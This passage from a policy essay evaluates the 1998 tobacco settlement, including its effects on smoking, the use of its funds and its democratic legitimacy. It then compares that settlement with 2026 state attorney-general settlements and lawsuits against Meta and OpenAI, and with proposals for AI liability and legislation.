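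Some of this evidence is weaker than Derthick suggests. The companies had begun a large advertising campaign against the bill in April 1998, so polls that spring partly reflected the campaign's effect. In another poll, 38 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate tobacco, 31 percent said about the right amount, and 28 percent said too much. A typical voter was therefore fairly content, but more people wanted stricter rules than looser ones.

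We also cannot tell from the polls whether Congress was captured in 1965. If the companies misled the public for decades, as Kessler found, that may be part of why voters were content. But Derthick notes that even after newspapers had published the companies' secrets, the public remained much less hostile to the companies than the activists were.

Referendums are a better test than polls, because voters can act without the legislature. California's voters approved a tobacco tax that helped pay for anti-smoking work, which suggests that many people there wanted stronger action on smoking than their legislators had taken. The evidence supports the claim of capture on warnings and product safety in the earlier decades, but not the claim that the public of the late 1990s wanted attorneys general to make the companies pay.

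### Prices, smoking and the settlement money

The settlement did reduce smoking. A pack cost an average of $2.175 before the settlement. Viscusi and Hersch estimate the effect of adding 40 cents by using the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. In studies of cigarettes, it ranges from −0.4 to −0.7.

- Price increase: 0.40 ÷ 2.175 = 18.4 percent
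- Smaller effect on sales: 18.4 × −0.4 = about −7 percent
- Larger effect on sales: 18.4 × −0.7 = about −13 percent

In a 2004 study that Viscusi and Hersch cite, Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon estimated that the agreement reduced smoking rates by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5 percent among older adults. These are percentages of the existing rate, so a 13 percent reduction would lower a group's smoking rate from 30 percent to about 26 percent.

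The contribution of the advertising rules is harder to determine. In 2005 dollars, the companies' spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, but their total marketing budget rose from $8 billion to $13 billion because they spent much more on discounts, which partly offset the higher prices. Robert Rabin (2015), a law professor who reviewed decades of tobacco policy, credits most of the decline in smoking to information, clean-air rules and taxes, and rates litigation and advertising controls as less successful. But a settlement that raises prices works much like a tax, so litigation deserves some of the credit for the effect of higher prices.

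States spent little of their settlement money on reducing smoking. Derthick reports that about 9 percent went to prevention in fiscal year 2000–2001. Illinois used 72 percent of its money for property tax relief in fiscal 2001, and North Dakota put 45 percent into water projects and flood control. Viscusi and Hersch report that from fiscal year 2000 to 2005, the states in the agreement gave $1.9 billion, or 3.5 percent of the total, to tobacco control and $2.0 billion to tobacco growers and economic development in tobacco regions. Another 30 percent went to health programs, and 23 percent covered budget shortfalls.

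Legislatures were entitled to make these choices, but the choices make it harder to defend the settlement as a way of giving the public the anti-smoking policy that legislatures had refused to provide. Once lawmakers had the money for such a policy, most preferred to spend it on something else.

### Did the suits replace legislation or lead to it?

Derthick later wrote that tobacco policy had been "largely removed from legislatures", and Kersh and Morone quote this with approval in *The New Politics of Public Health*. The claim was true of the 1998 deal but not of the following decade, when most states raised their cigarette taxes. Viscusi and Hersch think the settlement encouraged these increases, and they cite Trogdon and Sloan's estimate that it had raised state taxes by 10 cents a pack by 2002. That would be a real effect on legislation, but small compared with the total increases in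 many states.

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Companies had to tell the agency what was in their cigarettes and could no longer call them "light" or "mild". The law banned flavors such as clove, though not menthol, and required larger warnings. It does not let the FDA ban all cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine, and under its own terms it sets no precedent for other industries.

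Viscusi and Hersch see the act as the end of an effort that began with the failed national deal of 1997, which would have given the FDA similar powers. The lawsuits probably helped by bringing that deal to Congress and by damaging the industry's reputation. But the FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes before any state settled, and the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000 meant that only Congress could give it the power. Congress didn't act until eleven years after the settlement, so the lawsuits were probably only partly responsible.

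The act was also open to constitutional challenges, which the companies had given up under the settlement. They sued over the act's marketing rules. In 2010 a federal judge upheld the larger warnings but struck down a ban on color in packaging and marketing materials as a violation of free speech.

Fewer people smoking is a very good result, but it doesn't show that attorneys general had the right to impose the charge. Officials need to know the limits of their power before they act, when nobody can be sure how a policy will turn out. A later attorney general could use the same method for a worse policy. There were also other ways to reduce smoking, since state legislatures could and did raise cigarette taxes.

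The case for litigation is stronger when legislatures have failed to get the facts or have protected a company from claims that it broke the law. A state can then sue, obtain the documents, and ask a court to decide, as the federal government did before Judge Kessler. Industry capture of the legislature may even justify a settlement that compensates the state for past harm. It is a much weaker reason to let the state's lawyers and the industry agree to impose a permanent charge on future customers, especially when the evidence that legislators ignored the public is so mixed.

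## Do attorney general lawsuits and deals with AI companies raise the same problems?

The closest recent parallel to the tobacco settlement is a deal with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years and to restrict how teenagers use both apps. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), the states had accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks of its apps, using features that encouraged compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

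Every state signed except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Sources usually put the number of signatories at 51 or 52, because JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) counts three territories and EFF (2026), a digital rights group, lists four. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, so some headlines give a combined total of $18 billion.

### A trial that ended in its second week

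Four states took Meta to trial on August 18, seeking about $200 billion in penalties. When the two sides settled, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the day they submitted it, according to PPC Land (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) describes the legal test as whether a settlement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. Same-day approval fits Morriss's complaint that judges look less closely at settlements than at contested cases, although this judge knew the litigation well after overseeing it for years.

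Users aged 13 to 17 can now spend at most two hours a day across the two apps and cannot use them from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default and turn off notifications during school hours. Parents who link their account to their child's can loosen many of these restrictions. An outside auditor will check that Meta complies, but the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. That would make the deal less transparent than the tobacco settlements, which made company documents public.

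California Attorney General Rob Bonta defended the deal as the work of a bipartisan coalition that had won strong protections for children. The British magazine Prospect calls policymaking by settlement "arguably undemocratic", but says companies lobby so well that litigation can be the only way to get things done. Litigation may not have been the only way in this case. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who welcomed the deal, thought a bill pending in California had helped push Meta to settle.

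New Mexico had already gone to trial against Meta and won, obtaining a judgment of nearly $1 billion earlier in August, according to the privacy group EPIC. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained in Fortune's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026) that the other states' deal was weaker than what New Mexico had won, a comparison that was not possible in the tobacco cases.

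### Did the states get around the First Amendment?

Jawboning is government pressure on a private company to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully restrict itself. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the states jawboned Meta. In 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a California law that would have required hiding like counts from minors, as the settlement does. If California can't pass such a rule, Kosseff says, it should not be able to get it by suing.

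Meta did agree, but Kosseff points to a 2024 Supreme Court case about a New York regulator accused of threatening financial companies that did business with the National Rifle Association. The Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not use state power to punish or suppress speech they dislike. Meta was under heavy pressure too, having warned that it could owe up to $1.4 trillion if it lost.

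This argument is too broad if it implies that every settlement of a large lawsuit is coercive. The states had filed real claims, which a judge had allowed to go to trial. A better test is whether each term deals with the conduct the states challenged. The time limits clearly do, because the states accused Meta of encouraging compulsive use. The rules limiting teenagers' exposure to content about gambling or "risky stunts" have much less to do with that accusation.

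Kosseff is more convincing about people who were not in court. The cigarette companies gave up their own right to advertise, but Meta's users never agreed to give up anything. Meta must estimate the age of every user in the states that signed, and a new user who refuses will be treated as a teenager after two weeks. Within a year, any commercial method Meta uses must misclassify no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. EFF points out that the deal doesn't limit how often Meta can misclassify adults as teenagers, though those adults can appeal.

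EFF also worries about who will enforce the content rules. Most of the rules match Meta's existing policies, but attorneys general now have ten years in which they can take Meta to court over them. EFF fears that an attorney general could press Meta to hide information about abortion medication from teenagers.

### Rules for companies that were not in court

Meta owes about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion only if its rivals accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix list the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Calvert mentions only TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube. If the rivals meet these conditions, Meta would also tighten its own limits to one hour a day per app and a nine-hour block at night, according to the newsletter Platformer. A rival can meet the conditions on conduct by settling with the states, complying voluntarily or following a new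 law that requires the same conduct.

Calvert quotes the criticism that this is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta used the lawsuit to gain control over its industry's rules. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt similarly wrote, in a headline quoted by Outside the Beltway, that Meta had paid to write the child safety rules for every other platform.

Masnick thinks Meta wanted these rules, while Kosseff thinks the states forced Meta to accept them. Both could be partly right, since a company that must accept a restriction has reason to want its competitors to face it too. In its announcement on the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) called the terms a "new industry standard" and asked TikTok and YouTube to adopt them.

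The tobacco agreement cut the signers' payments if they lost customers to companies that hadn't signed, while Meta pays more if its rivals join its deal (Fortune, 2026). Meta's deal is less coercive than the tobacco charge on companies that never signed, because TikTok and YouTube can still refuse to join and defend themselves in court.

But about $5 billion for the states now depends on whether other companies accept terms like Meta's. An attorney general who thinks a different rule would protect children better has a financial reason not to ask for it. Legislatures have a similar incentive because a law can count toward meeting that condition, much as they did with the tobacco settlement's qualifying statutes.

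### The suits against OpenAI

Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement "puts all of the AI developers on notice". States had already begun taking action against AI companies by then. Earlier in 2026, Kentucky brought the first state suit over an AI chatbot, against the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026). On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Less than two weeks later, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company.

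Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in their own courts but used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when it had reason to know they could cause serious harm, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

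Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month under its consumer protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the use of a road or clean water.

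### Enforcing a law or writing a new one

Most of these suits have a better claim to democratic authority than the tobacco settlement did. State legislatures passed the laws against unfair and deceptive business practices and gave attorneys general the job of enforcing them. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes those laws as the basis of all eight October suits. To win, a state has to prove that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly. A judge could then order the company to stop and impose penalties the legislature set.

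California's nuisance claim is harder to defend on these grounds. "Unreasonable interference" is a vague standard, and a judge would have to decide, with little guidance from the legislature, how much risk from an AI model is too much. But courts can order a company to end a nuisance before anyone else gets hurt, which may matter for AI.

Private suits raise even fewer problems. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against OpenAI on behalf of people who say its products harmed them, adding to about a dozen they had already filed. If these plaintiffs win damages, OpenAI will pay for past harm, as in any other injury case. Other AI companies may become more careful as a result, but they can decide for themselves how.

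A negotiated code for the whole industry would be different, because the objection to the tobacco settlement would apply to it in full. Suppose OpenAI settled with forty states by accepting age checks, limits on what its chatbots may discuss and a testing schedule for new models, and agreed to pay more if Google and Anthropic accepted the same terms. The original claims might have been about misleading advertisements, but the result would be a general AI law that no legislature had voted on.

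The evidence of self-interest is weaker than it was for tobacco. Eight states share the same lawyers, which resembles the use of private firms in the tobacco suits, so it matters a lot whether the states have promised contingency fees. OpenAI had also filed for a stock market listing only days before the investigation. This gave the attorneys general extra leverage, because a company about to sell shares wants to settle its legal disputes, but it doesn't show that they chose the date for that reason.

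Many people with a stake in an AI settlement would have no part in the talks, including adults who use chatbots for work or medical questions and small developers for whom an outside audit might cost more than they earn. Companies that release their models for anyone to download would have a particular problem, because they can't check the age of people who run a copy on their own computers.

Free speech would also be a bigger issue than it was for tobacco. A chatbot's main product is text, so most rules about its behavior are rules about what it can write. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects that text. In May 2025, early in a private suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

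Meta's settlement is easier to undo than the tobacco agreement because its obligations end after ten years. Its guaranteed payments also don't rise when teenagers spend more time on the apps, so they work less like a tax. But ten years is a long time in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years before these suits, and in October 2026 it was adding autonomous agents to the product. Rules written for a chatbot might make no sense for whatever replaces it. A court can change a consent judgment when circumstances change, but normally one of the parties has to ask for the change.

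### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

Attorneys general have obtained one set of rules for an AI company without suing it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change.

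In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, in return for commitments. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board kept the authority to stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

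These terms came out of private talks and affect how a leading company makes decisions about AI safety, so they look a lot like regulation through litigation. But the attorneys general had much clearer authority, because supervising charities is an established part of their job and the commitments mostly protect the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit. The commitments also apply only to OpenAI, so they impose no costs on its competitors.

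The arrangement is hard to enforce because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a safety committee is using its powers, and the states have to rely largely on what the company tells them. The commitments did not stop California from suing a year later over OpenAI's safety claims.

### Could damages prevent a disaster?

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and some harms people fear from AI would be too large for any company to pay for. A developer that might cause a trillion dollars of damage can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

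The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favors liability as a way of governing AI, proposed a solution in 2024. He would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care, and would require them to carry insurance. He would also let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a disaster. Suppose that an AI system caused $1 million of damage, and that the same conduct had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

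- Expected cost of the catastrophe: $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million
- Total damages: $1 million + $100 million = $101 million

The developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money. Regulating through the courts this way avoids much of what critics dislike about the tobacco settlement, because nobody negotiates a set of rules and each company decides how to make its products safer.

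The policy analyst Dean Ball is skeptical of relying on liability because he worries that judges and juries would make AI policy case by case, with results that developers could not predict. In 2025 he proposed that developers who meet the standards of government-approved private bodies be protected from some lawsuits. His concern about predictability applies especially to Weil's punitive damages, since the award depends on the probability of something that has never happened. If one expert put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the extra damages in the example would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Weil's plan would also do nothing about a catastrophe that came without a smaller accident first.

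### Have legislatures failed to act on AI?

Defenders of the tobacco suits said that the industry had captured the legislatures. It is difficult to make that argument about AI companies and state legislatures. In September 2025 California required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and authorized its attorney general to enforce the law. A month later it passed rules for companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or partner. New York adopted its own law on advanced models in December.

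The industry has also won some important fights. California's legislature passed a stronger AI safety bill in 2024 and a bill restricting children's use of companion chatbots in 2025. Technology companies lobbied against both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. Newsom said the first focused too much on the size of models and that the second might keep minors from using chatbots altogether. His objections may have been sincere, but the vetoes are the best evidence for the capture argument in the states. Even so, an attorney general who secured a vetoed bill's requirements through a settlement would be overriding an elected governor.

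At the federal level, the dispute is mostly about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. Supporters of a federal override say companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents say Congress would remove the states' rules without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department, through an executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

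Platformer argued that rules like those in Meta's settlement "ought to be a matter for Congress". If Congress did override state AI laws, the attorneys general might still be able to sue under general consumer protection laws, and those suits would become more important. The attorneys general could say, with more justification than the tobacco lawyers had, that their legislatures had acted and been blocked. But they would be using settlements to get around a vote in Congress. That would be easy to defend if they only enforced laws against deception, and much harder if they negotiated the same AI rules that Congress had just forbidden the states to pass.
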